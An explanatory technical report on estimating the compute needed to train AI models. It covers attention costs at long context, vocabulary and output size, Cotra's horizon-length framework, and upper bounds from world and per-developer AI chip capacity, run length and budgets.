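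The models in *DeepSeek-V4* merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. Some layers merge them moderately and then select the most relevant entries, while others merge them much more heavily and use all the entries. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens in context, the Pro model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the smaller Flash model needs 10% as many. These figures are for running the models, so they don't directly give the reduction in training computation.

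If a model has an ordinary shape, the standard formula gives an upper limit on the computation needed for attention, even when the analyst doesn't know which kind of attention the model uses.

### When length does dominate

The formula divides the input length by the model's width, so long inputs add relatively more computation in narrow models. The table below shows the computation per token as a multiple of the computation due to the parameters, for three widths from the GPT-3 family with full attention in every layer. Each cell gives a lower figure that excludes masked positions and a higher one that includes them.

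| Width | 2,048 tokens | 131,072 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 15 to 29 | 110 to 218 |
| 4,096 | 1.04 to 1.08 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 21 to 42 |
| 12,288 | 1.01 to 1.03 | 1.9 to 2.8 | 7.8 to 14.6 |

Excluding masked positions, attention requires as much computation as the parameters do when the input length is 12 times the model's width. That length is about 9,200 tokens for the narrowest model in the table and 147,000 for the widest.

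Attention adds a smaller share in very small models than the formula gives, because scoring the whole vocabulary in the output layer is a large part of their arithmetic. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reports operation counts for models between 96 and 1,504 wide, all with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Attention adds between 10% and 21%, with the largest share at a width of 384. The formula gives 44% for that width, but the output layer accounts for more than half of the model's parameter arithmetic.

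Once attention dominates the computation, multiplying by the length ratio is a reasonable approximation. Going from 131,072 to 1,000,000 tokens makes the input 7.6 times as long. Excluding masked positions, the computation per token rises by a factor of 7.2 in the model with a width of 768 and 4.1 in the one with a width of 12,288. With the same model and number of training tokens, the increase never exceeds the length ratio, so the ratio is an upper bound, though often a very loose one.

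That bound holds only if both lengths are those of the sequences used in training. Llama 3.1 405B accepts 131,072 tokens, but most of its training used sequences of 8,192. A model of the same shape trained entirely on sequences 100 times as long as that limit would process 13.1 million tokens at a time, 1,600 times as many as in most of Llama's training. With full attention, it would need roughly 65 to 125 times as much computation per token, so multiplying by 100 for length would be about right, but only by coincidence. If 5% of the training tokens were in such sequences, total computation would rise by a factor of about four to seven.

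Even a small amount of extra computation for attention can matter near a legal threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion training tokens for the Pro model, which gives a 6ND estimate of 9.7e24 FLOP. Attention would need to add just over 3% to push the total past the 1e25 FLOP threshold.

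## How the size of the output changes the cost

"Output size" can mean the size of a model's vocabulary, the length of an answer, or the number of possible answers. For GPT-3, these are about 50,000 tokens, at most about 2,000 tokens, and a number with more than 9,600 digits. A larger vocabulary adds some arithmetic for each token, and a longer answer adds tokens, but the number of possible answers has no direct effect on the amount of computation.

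### Choosing from a larger vocabulary

A language model's output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, using d parameters for each, where d is the model's width. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so for a vocabulary of V tokens

output layer, forward pass = 2 × d × V FLOP per token

Kaplan and colleagues list the same figure in their breakdown of a Transformer's operations. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, as it does for the other layers.

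GPT-3's output layer takes 2 × 12,288 × 50,257 ≈ 1.2e9 FLOP per token, about 0.35% of the 3.5e11 FLOP for the parameters in the other layers. The computation in those other layers doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary 200 times larger, about 10 million tokens, the output layer would take 2.5e11 FLOP per token and the total would rise by about 70%. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 200 would overestimate the new total by a factor of almost 120.

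The same applies to the hypothetical model with a vocabulary 100 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B's. Llama's width is 16,384, so its output layer has about 2.1 billion of the 405 billion parameters. Making that layer 100 times as large would increase the arithmetic by about half.

A model that chooses among ten million actions doesn't need a vocabulary of ten million tokens. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which can form 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, two-token sequences, so a model with that vocabulary could name any of the actions in two steps.

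A larger vocabulary can also save computation, because each token then covers more text. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) compares the requirements of models that read words and models that read single characters. Both datasets were 3.9 gigabytes, but one contained 768 million words and the other 3.48 billion characters, about 4.5 times as many tokens. In a model of GPT-3's size, switching from words to characters would save less than 1% of the arithmetic per token but multiply the number of tokens by about 4.5.

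### Small models

Dividing the output layer's operations by those of the other layers gives

2dV / (2 × 12 × layers × d²) = V / (12 × layers × d)

The output layer therefore takes a larger share of the computation in models that are narrow or have few layers. The table shows the formula's results for four of the models Brown and colleagues trained. These results leave out the computation used to compare tokens in attention.

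| GPT-3 version | Layers | Width | Output layer's share of the total | Total with a vocabulary 200 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 12 | 768 | 31% | 63 times as much |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 7.9% | 17 times |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 3.1% | 7.2 times |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 0.35% | 1.7 times |

For the smallest model, multiplying by 200 would give a result only about three times too high. The 2017 Transformer is also small enough for the output layer to matter. That layer accounts for about a fifth of the operations in Epoch AI's count and 15% in the corrected count.

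Designers can reduce this computation by passing fewer numbers to the output layer. Hestness and colleagues did this in their plan for a recurrent language model, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The estimated time per training step fell from about 115 seconds to 9.9 seconds, even though they also enlarged the vocabulary.

### Longer outputs

When people use a language model, it generates one token, adds it to the text and runs again to generate the next. In training on existing text, the answer is already there, so the model processes the question and answer together and predicts the next token at every position in a single pass.

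Tokens in the answer count towards D, the number of training tokens, just as tokens in the question do. If each training example has a question of 200 tokens and an answer of 100, making the answers ten times as long increases each example from 300 to 1,200 tokens. With the same number of examples, the computation involving the model's parameters rises fourfold. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers, also requires computation to generate those answers during training.

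Many image and video generators start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps, each of which processes the whole picture. Making a picture in 50 steps takes about 50 times as much arithmetic as a single pass. The steps don't usually multiply the training compute, though, because the program typically adds a random amount of noise to each training picture and trains the network to remove it in one pass. A training estimate would need to include all 50 steps only if the developer also trained the model on pictures it had generated from start to finish.

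Training on larger pictures takes more computation. Doubling the height and width quadruples the number of positions, so each training picture takes at least four times as much arithmetic, and more if attention accounts for much of the total. Longer videos also take more arithmetic because they add frames to every pass.

### The number of possible outputs

GPT-3 can process 2,048 tokens at once, with 50,257 possibilities for each. The number of different texts that fill this window is

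50,257^2,048 ≈ 10^9,628

Nearly all of a language model's possible outputs are gibberish. If training had required even one operation for each possible output, GPT-3's 3.1e23 FLOP would have covered only a negligible fraction of them.

The model avoids this cost by splitting the probability of a text into a product:

P(text) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × ...

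The model scores all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary to calculate each factor, so a full window takes 2,048 × 50,257, or about 103 million, scores. The same parameters define a probability for each of the 10^9,628 possible texts, but the model calculates it only for the texts it processes. Finding the most probable text could require an enormous search, but training and ordinary use don't involve that search.

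Doubling GPT-3's context window to 4,096 tokens would multiply the number of possible texts by 10^9,628. With the same number of training tokens, its training compute would rise by about 1.4%, because attention would take more computation.

The computation a model needs would grow with the number of possible outputs if it scored every complete output separately. Suppose a game offers 30 moves at each turn. Scoring every sequence of ten moves would take 30^10, or about 590 trillion, scores, while choosing the moves one at a time takes 30 scores per turn, or 300 in total.

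### Harder tasks

The number of possible outputs is also a poor measure of difficulty. A task can be easy with a vast number of possible outputs, such as copying a 2,000-token text, or hard with only two, such as deciding whether an unproven mathematical claim is true. A difficult task can still require more training compute, because it may need a larger model or more training data.

Hestness and colleagues estimated how much more of each would be necessary to reach certain accuracy targets. For models that predict words, they used an earlier finding that the error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.066. Reducing the error from 3.37 to 2.48 on their scale would take

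(3.37 / 2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 100 times as much data

The model size needed grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.68, so 100 times as much data would require a model about 23 times larger (100^0.68). The last column below is the product of the increases in data and model size.

| Task | Error now and target | Data | Model size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 9.5% to 4% of characters wrong | 33 times | 6.6 times | about 220 times |
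| Image classification | 19.4% to 5% of images wrong | 81 times | 12 times | about 970 times |
| Predicting words | 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word | 100 times | 23 times | 2,300 times |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character | 971 times | 456 times | about 440,000 times |

Of the two language models, the one that predicts characters has by far the smaller vocabulary but needs the larger increase, partly because its target is more ambitious. These projections date from 2019 and extend the measured trends a long way, so the multipliers are of little use for today's models. But they show how requiring fewer errors can raise compute by orders of magnitude while vocabulary and output length stay the same.

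### Horizon length

Long tasks may also need more training because feedback is rare. A language model learns from a prediction at every token, while a model playing a long game may get feedback only at the end. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that getting feedback on a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours of play.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, included this in an estimate of the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, which she took to mean a model that could make the economy grow about ten times faster. Her formula is

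training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would have in one second, which for text is the few words a person can read in that time. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed, with K and α estimated from earlier research. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. Cotra defines it as the amount of data needed, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. H is large if an action's consequences take a long time to appear, if feedback is noisy, or if important situations are rare.

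She used the formula to estimate the cost of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and at least 3 billion parameters:

3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2.3e25 FLOP

Cotra's result is 2e25, which matches a parameter count of 3e9. The calculation printed in her report uses 1e11 parameters instead, which would give 3.9e26.

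For transformative AI, she considered three ranges of horizon length with the same assumptions about the model's size.

| Horizon | Range | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

(She writes that the long range starts at 8.8 hours, but its median of one year fits only a range that starts at 1.7 weeks.) The compute figures come from wide probability distributions over all the inputs, so they don't rise exactly in proportion to the median horizon.

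Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon assumes that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. This ability probably evolved in animals over many generations, each lasting months or years. It might therefore also take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

### Why the horizon can be shorter than the task

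Cotra also gave several reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can reward a promising step without waiting for the final result, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. A model can imitate experts, or learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into longer ones. What it learns on short problems may also work on long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20. Its excellent fast combat made up for weaker long-term strategy.

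A task may also include only a few things that a model must learn over a long period. In Cotra's example, a simulated body has to learn to move, which gives feedback at every step, and to keep going left, which brings a reward only after 10,000 steps. If N data points concern movement and M concern direction, the average horizon is

(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

If 1% of the data points concern direction, the average is about 101 steps. If only one in 10,000 does, it is about 2.

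Nobody knows the right proportions for a real task, and the estimate is very sensitive to them. Cotra tried a model with horizons from one second to a billion seconds, in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which makes the estimate of training compute about 150,000 times higher.

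### A test with handwritten digits

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton et al., 2023) tested the effect of the horizon directly. The models had to identify handwritten digits and received rewards for their answers. Each digit was independent of the ones before it, so only the immediate reward was relevant. The researchers had the training program also credit each answer with rewards from later digits, over horizons of up to 256 steps. Those later rewards added noise, so the models needed more examples to learn the same thing.

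Theory predicted, and the experiments largely confirmed, that

examples needed ≈ a + b × horizon

where a and b depend on the model and the accuracy required. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger models. The fixed part, a, is what learning the task takes even when feedback is immediate. Suppose a is 1 million and b is 10,000. Extending the horizon from 1 step to 100 then raises the number of examples from about 1 million to 2 million. Extending it from 100 to 10,000 raises it to 101 million, a fiftyfold increase. Cotra's formula, which multiplies by the horizon, describes only the second case well. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

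The experiment also left out one of the main difficulties of long tasks, because the digits required no exploration. A model with little training on a game may never reach a situation where it gets useful feedback, so it has to explore or practise on easier versions first.

The amount of training a model needs can vary greatly between real tasks. Hilton and colleagues found that, for a model of a given size, efficient use of compute required about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with a horizon of one step. They consider horizon length a plausible cause but didn't isolate its effect in Dota 2. They also cite an earlier finding that models needed about 20 times as much training on small images as on text.

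*Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper about training AI agents on tasks with many turns, cites the digit experiments as evidence that a longer horizon changes the coefficient, but not the exponent, in the relationship between compute and the best model size. This would mean that the compute needed for every model size grows by the same factor. The evidence is weaker than the citation suggests, because the exponent also appeared to fall at longer horizons. Hilton and colleagues attribute this to larger models not having trained for long enough.

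### Objections to horizon length as a forecasting tool

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length isn't practical for estimating the compute transformative AI would need. Measuring it requires careful experiments on the task in question, and even leading laboratories have got similar measurements wrong. The alternative is to judge how long the feedback takes, which probably leads to overestimates. The feedback loops in running a company may last months or years, up to eight orders of magnitude longer than those in balancing a pole on one's hand, but people learn much of the job from feedback that arrives far sooner.

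The horizon also depends on the training method. A developer can do most of the training on short tasks and then use a small number of long ones, or make the tasks gradually harder. The researcher suggested estimating each phase separately, though he hadn't tested this. Suppose a model's first phase takes 1e25 FLOP with a horizon of one token. The second phase has a horizon of 1,000 tokens but only a ten-thousandth as many examples, so it adds 1e24 FLOP. Applying the longer horizon to the whole run would give 1e28 FLOP, about 900 times the two phases' combined total of 1.1e25 FLOP.

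Recent discussions often use "time horizon" to mean what METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures: the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback during training. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, treats the two as the same. It rules out Cotra's short horizon on the grounds that AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being as capable as people in general. But a model that learned mostly from short-horizon training may still complete long tasks, so METR's measurements can't show how long the training horizon must be.

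The review also argues that the choice of horizon made little difference to Cotra's forecast, which put the likely arrival of transformative AI around the 2050s. A bigger problem was that she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was closer to 200%. Effective compute, which combines this improvement with growth in computing, therefore increased 10.7-fold each year instead of 3.6-fold.

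At 10.7-fold a year, the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short and long horizons correspond to about seven years of progress, compared with nearly 13 at the slower rate. Faster progress therefore makes the choice of horizon less important for predicting a date. It doesn't narrow the estimates of how much compute a model would take with 2020 methods, where the medians alone range from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP.

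## World computing capacity as an upper bound

A training run can't use more chips than exist, so multiplying the combined speed of the world's AI chips by the length of the run gives an upper bound on its training compute. An analyst can calculate this bound without knowing anything about the model, so it applies even to models that nobody has built.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Chip makers rarely say how many AI chips they have sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database contains estimates of sales since 2022, based on financial reports, company statements and press coverage. To add up different kinds of chip, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 peaks at 1.979e15 FLOP/s and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1.299e15, so a million Trainium2s count as about 660,000 H100e.

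Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the total. The company reports its revenue from data-centre computing products every quarter. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the types of chip, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each share by an average price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the revenue was $102.3 billion. The H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, brought in about 80% of it at roughly $28,200 each:

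0.8 × $102.3 billion / $28,200 ≈ 2.9 million chips

Epoch AI's more detailed quarterly estimates add up to 2.7 million for the calendar year 2024.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. A typical Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so using Nvidia's numbers instead would raise the world total by about 0.9 million H100e, or less than 5%.

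The close match for the H100 and H200 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly after fixing an error in its program and getting a higher estimate than the number Nvidia had disclosed.

| Chip maker | Basis of the estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue and average prices | Prices, and the split between types of chip |
| Google | Estimated payments to its supplier, Broadcom, and estimated prices | Google discloses neither |
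| Amazon | The company's own count of its Trainium2 chips | Older and newer types of chip |
| AMD | Revenue and average prices | AMD rarely reports AI chips separately from its other data-centre chips |
| Huawei | Analysts' reports | The analysts disagree widely |
| Cambricon | Sales and revenue in its annual report | The speed of its chips |

The estimate for Google's chips, called TPUs, relies on the longest chain of assumptions. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 fiscal year. It has said that custom processors bring in 65% to 70% of such revenue, which comes to $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Subtracting about $1 billion from Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

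Epoch AI estimates a chip's price by adding up its manufacturing costs and assuming that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the price as margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for $2,500. For the newest TPU in 2025, this method gives about $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same payments would buy 50% more chips.

An indirect estimate of one company's chips can be very wrong with little effect on the world total. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon reported 1.4 million, so the estimate was 1.8 times the reported figure. The difference was about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total. Huawei's 2025 output is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips, but even the highest is only a few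 per cent of the world's capacity.

For most individual estimates, the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI believes the makers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Chips sold and chips in use

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some weren't running yet. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave said installing new hardware took about three months. Nvidia may also record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before they reach a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore uses earlier sales figures to estimate how many chips were operating at the end of 2025. Assuming a delay of three months gives about 16 million H100e, and assuming six months gives about 12 million.

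The sales total includes chips that owners have since retired, but this makes little difference because chip makers sold more than half of the stock in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown by an average of 3.3x a year since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the capacity added each quarter grew at about 6x a year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown at about 2.5x a year since 2024. This growth may have slowed further in 2026, but that could be a temporary lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

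Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 would have grown to about 42 million a year later. That total is an extrapolation, but the available sales figures also point to rapid growth. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e, a tenth of what all chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

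### One year of the world's chips

With 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a peak speed of just under 1e15 FLOP/s. A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so 16 million H100e could perform

16e6 × 1e15 × 3.15e7 ≈ 5e29 FLOP

in a year at full speed. At a realistic utilization of 30% to 40%, the result is 1.5e29 to 2e29 FLOP.

The calculation uses 16-bit speed, although H100e are based on 8-bit speed. Most AI chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the number of H100e is usually about the same either way. But each H100e would also be twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the ceiling would double if the whole run used them. Blackwell chips double their speed again with 4-bit numbers, which would further increase their contribution to the total.

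For some chips, the number of H100e also depends on the number format. Cambricon's main AI chip counts as 0.26 H100e at 8 bits, but one report of its 16-bit speed would make it 0.35, over a third more. Cambricon sells too few chips for this to noticeably change the world total, but the same difference in a larger maker's chips would.

The table shows how much the ceiling depends on these choices.

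| Chips | Number format | Utilization | Computation in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million H100e | 16-bit | 30% | 1.1e29 FLOP |
| 16 million H100e | 16-bit | 40% | 2.0e29 FLOP |
| 16 million H100e | 16-bit | 100% | 5.0e29 FLOP |
| 20 million H100e | 8-bit | 100% | 1.2e30 FLOP |

The last row is closest to a strict upper bound because it is calculated as if every chip sold ran at full speed. Allowing a factor of 1.5 for errors in the chip count and another 10% for missing manufacturers raises the estimate to about 2e30 FLOP.

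A run during 2026 could also use chips installed after it began. If the stock grows 2.6x over the year at a steady rate, its average size is (2.6 − 1) / ln 2.6 ≈ 1.7 times its initial size, which would raise all the figures in the table by the same factor.

By the size-ratio estimate, a model with 100 times the input length and vocabulary of Llama 3.1 405B would take 3.8e29 FLOP to train. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the run would occupy the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 for nearly two years, so nobody could have completed it within a year on those chips. With 8-bit numbers throughout, all the chips together could only just have finished within a year. Exceeding the ceiling doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because a hypothetical model might need that much computation.

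No real training run could use nearly all of the world's computing capacity, because many companies own the chips and use them for other work. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Even if one of them used all its chips for a single run, it would need its competitors' chips to reach the upper bound.

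### One developer's chips

A tighter ceiling counts only the chips that one developer can use. OpenAI rents most of its chips from cloud companies and has disclosed how much power its data centres can supply: 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into chips. With its share of the servers and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,453 watts. A GB200, the most common Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. With 1.48 H100s for every GB200, each megawatt supports

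(1.48 + 2.53) / (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) × 1,000,000 ≈ 945 H100e

so 1,900 megawatts support about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model also includes older chips and gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The lower end of the interval partly reflects a small chance that OpenAI's power figure includes cooling and other building needs.

A separate estimate starts from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing this by rental prices and adjusting for growth during the year gives 1.64 million H100e. For the end of 2024, the two methods agree less well, with 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

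If OpenAI used its entire fleet for 100 days at 30% utilization, it could perform

1.74e6 × 1e15 × 8.64e6 × 0.3 ≈ 4.5e27 FLOP

or about nine times the estimate for Grok 4. The table below repeats the calculation for the five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | FLOP in 100 days | Range from the 90% interval |
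|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 4.5e27 | 3.2e27 to 5.7e27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 4.1e27 | 2.6e27 to 6.6e27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 3.1e27 | 2.2e27 to 4.5e27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 2.6e27 | 1.6e27 to 4.2e27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 1.6e27 | 1.4e27 to 1.8e27 |

An analyst who doesn't know which company will train a model should use the highest figure in the table, 6.6e27, instead of OpenAI's median. Even that may be too low, because Google owned about 5 million H100e in total and could in principle give DeepMind more of them.

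These figures combine a developer's whole fleet with a typical running time and utilization, so they aren't strict bounds. For a strict bound on OpenAI, an analyst could assume that 2.19 million H100e run for a full year at 56.5% of their 8-bit peak speed, the utilization that Google reached with LaMDA. That gives 7.7e28 FLOP, 17 times the 100-day figure.

### From a whole fleet to one run

Developers need many of their chips to answer users' requests and try out new ideas. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If the final run gets half of the R&D compute, which is more than final runs received in 2024, the upper bound falls by a factor of four.

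| Chips used | H100e | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 1.74 million | 4.5e27 |
| Half, after serving users | 0.87 million | 2.3e27 |
| A quarter, after other research as well | 0.44 million | 1.1e27 |

The last row is still about twice the estimate for Grok 4. But a company can change these shares. OpenAI could delay experiments or restrict its products for three months, so an analyst who needs an upper bound shouldn't subtract these shares.

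The number is lower still if all the chips in a run have to be at one site. At the end of 2025, a data-centre campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. It could perform 1.2e27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. A developer can split a run among several sites, but the chips then have to exchange results over longer and usually slower connections. The run may also be less efficient if the sites have different kinds of chip, because faster chips may have to wait for slower ones.

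Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which studied an earlier period, found a doubling every nine months and attributed it to 1.6x annual increases in both the number of chips and the speed of each chip.

The computation used to train a model can be far below the upper bound. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, enough for 1.0e27 FLOP in 100 days. Two months later it released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.4e25 FLOP to train, about a sixteenth as much. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 earlier in 2024, when it had fewer chips, but even the roughly 103,000 H100e it had at the end of 2023 could have performed four times the estimated amount in 100 days.

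A training run isn't likely just because it fits under the upper bound. GPT-5's final run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's fleet of chips had grown by then.

### The length of a run

Doubling the length of a training run doubles the maximum computation it can use, so an upper bound has to limit training time as well as the number of chips. Large runs usually last two to four months. A developer could train for several years, but the run would keep using old chips while competitors started later with more and better ones.

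A simple model shows how growth in computing capacity limits the length of a run. Suppose a developer wants to do as much training as possible before a fixed date, using only the chips it has when the run begins. Its fleet grows at a steady rate g, so starting L years before the deadline means starting with a fleet smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The total computation is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

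which is greatest when L = 1/g.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, so g = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The best length is 1/1.39 ≈ 0.72 years, or nearly nine months. For a developer whose capacity grows 2.5x a year, the best length is about 13 months. Starting any earlier would reduce the total, because the smaller initial fleet would outweigh the extra time.

Developers also gain from waiting because training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, each year's delay gains the developer another factor of three. For OpenAI, the rate becomes ln 4 + ln 3 ≈ 2.48 per year, and the best length for a training run falls to about five months.

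A year is therefore a reasonable maximum length for a training run by a company in a fast-growing industry. This limit is less reliable if the developer's supply of chips has stopped growing, for example because it can no longer import them, or if the developer can add new chips to a run in progress. In either case, an analyst may need to allow two years, which doubles the bound.

### Ceilings set by money

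A budget can also limit a training run. In a 2020 calculation, Dewey allowed between $1 billion and $100 billion for a single run. These amounts would buy 6e26 to 6e28 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour, assuming the 1.2e18 FLOP per chip-hour that Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 averaged.

Spending has reached this range only for a company's computing as a whole. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That budget has to cover training, experiments and services for users. Dewey's upper figure is twice the budget, and the lower figure is 2% of it. Industry-wide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year.

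A budget converted at today's prices can exceed what money can actually buy. At $2 each, $100 billion would pay for 50 billion chip-hours. To use them all in 100 days, a developer would need

50e9 / 2,400 ≈ 21 million H100e

which is more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Spread over a year, the same purchase would require 5.7 million H100e, still more than three times OpenAI's fleet.

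Prices would also rise long before one customer had rented so many chips. Epoch AI reports that strong demand, mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, had already raised the price of a chip-hour by about 30% in 2026. If the price rises from $2 to $2.60, a fixed budget buys 23% less compute.

If the developer bought the chips instead of renting them, $100 billion would pay for 4 million H100s at $25,000 each, not counting servers or buildings. In 100 days at 30% utilization, those chips would perform 1.0e28 FLOP. This is a sixth of the rental estimate, because the purchase price covers the chips' whole working life.

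Limits based on budget are most useful for smaller developers. A company with $10 million could rent about 6e24 FLOP of computing at these prices, which is below the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. The world's stock of chips would give a limit tens of thousands of times higher.

### Older estimates of all the world's computers

Before detailed counts of AI chips existed, researchers estimated the capacity of computers in general. In 2011, Hilbert and López estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4e18 instructions per second in 2007 and that this capacity had been growing by 58% a year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later estimated that the world's total computing capacity in 2015 was 2e20 to 1.5e21 FLOP/s.

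The AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 16 million H100s and had a combined 16-bit speed of about 1.6e22 FLOP/s. That is 11 to 80 times AI Impacts' estimate for all computers in 2015. Using the 2015 figure as a ceiling today would therefore rule out training runs that are possible.

Extending Hilbert and López's growth rate to 2025 gives 6.4e18 × 1.58^18 ≈ 2.4e22 instructions per second. This is close to the combined speed of the AI chips, but only by coincidence. The estimate counts instructions rather than FLOPs, and one instruction on an AI chip can start thousands of multiplications and additions. The estimate also covers only general-purpose computers, so it leaves out the specialised chips that do nearly all the computation in large training runs.

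Much of the world's general-purpose capacity is in phones, personal computers and office servers, which couldn't exchange results quickly enough to train a large model. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and sending them over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes

350e9 × 8 / 1e8 = 28,000 seconds

or nearly eight hours. GPT-3's training program adjusted the parameters about 94,000 times. If each adjustment required one such transfer, the transfers alone would take 83 years. Compressing the data or exchanging it less often would help, but few home computers could even hold the whole model in memory.

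General-purpose computing capacity can be too high or too low a ceiling on a training run, because it includes many machines that would be useless for the run and may leave out the chips that matter most.

### How quickly the ceilings rise

An upper bound based on existing chips applies only to a particular date. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's whole fleet of chips could have performed about 2.7e26 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization, too little for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A year later, half the fleet could have completed that run in 100 days, and by the end of 2025, about a ninth could have.

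If OpenAI's capacity grows another 4x in 2026, as Epoch AI considers plausible, the 100-day ceiling will reach about 1.8e28 FLOP by the end of the year. The world's one-year ceiling was realistically 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2025. At 2.6x a year, it would grow fivefold and pass 1e30 FLOP about 20 months later.

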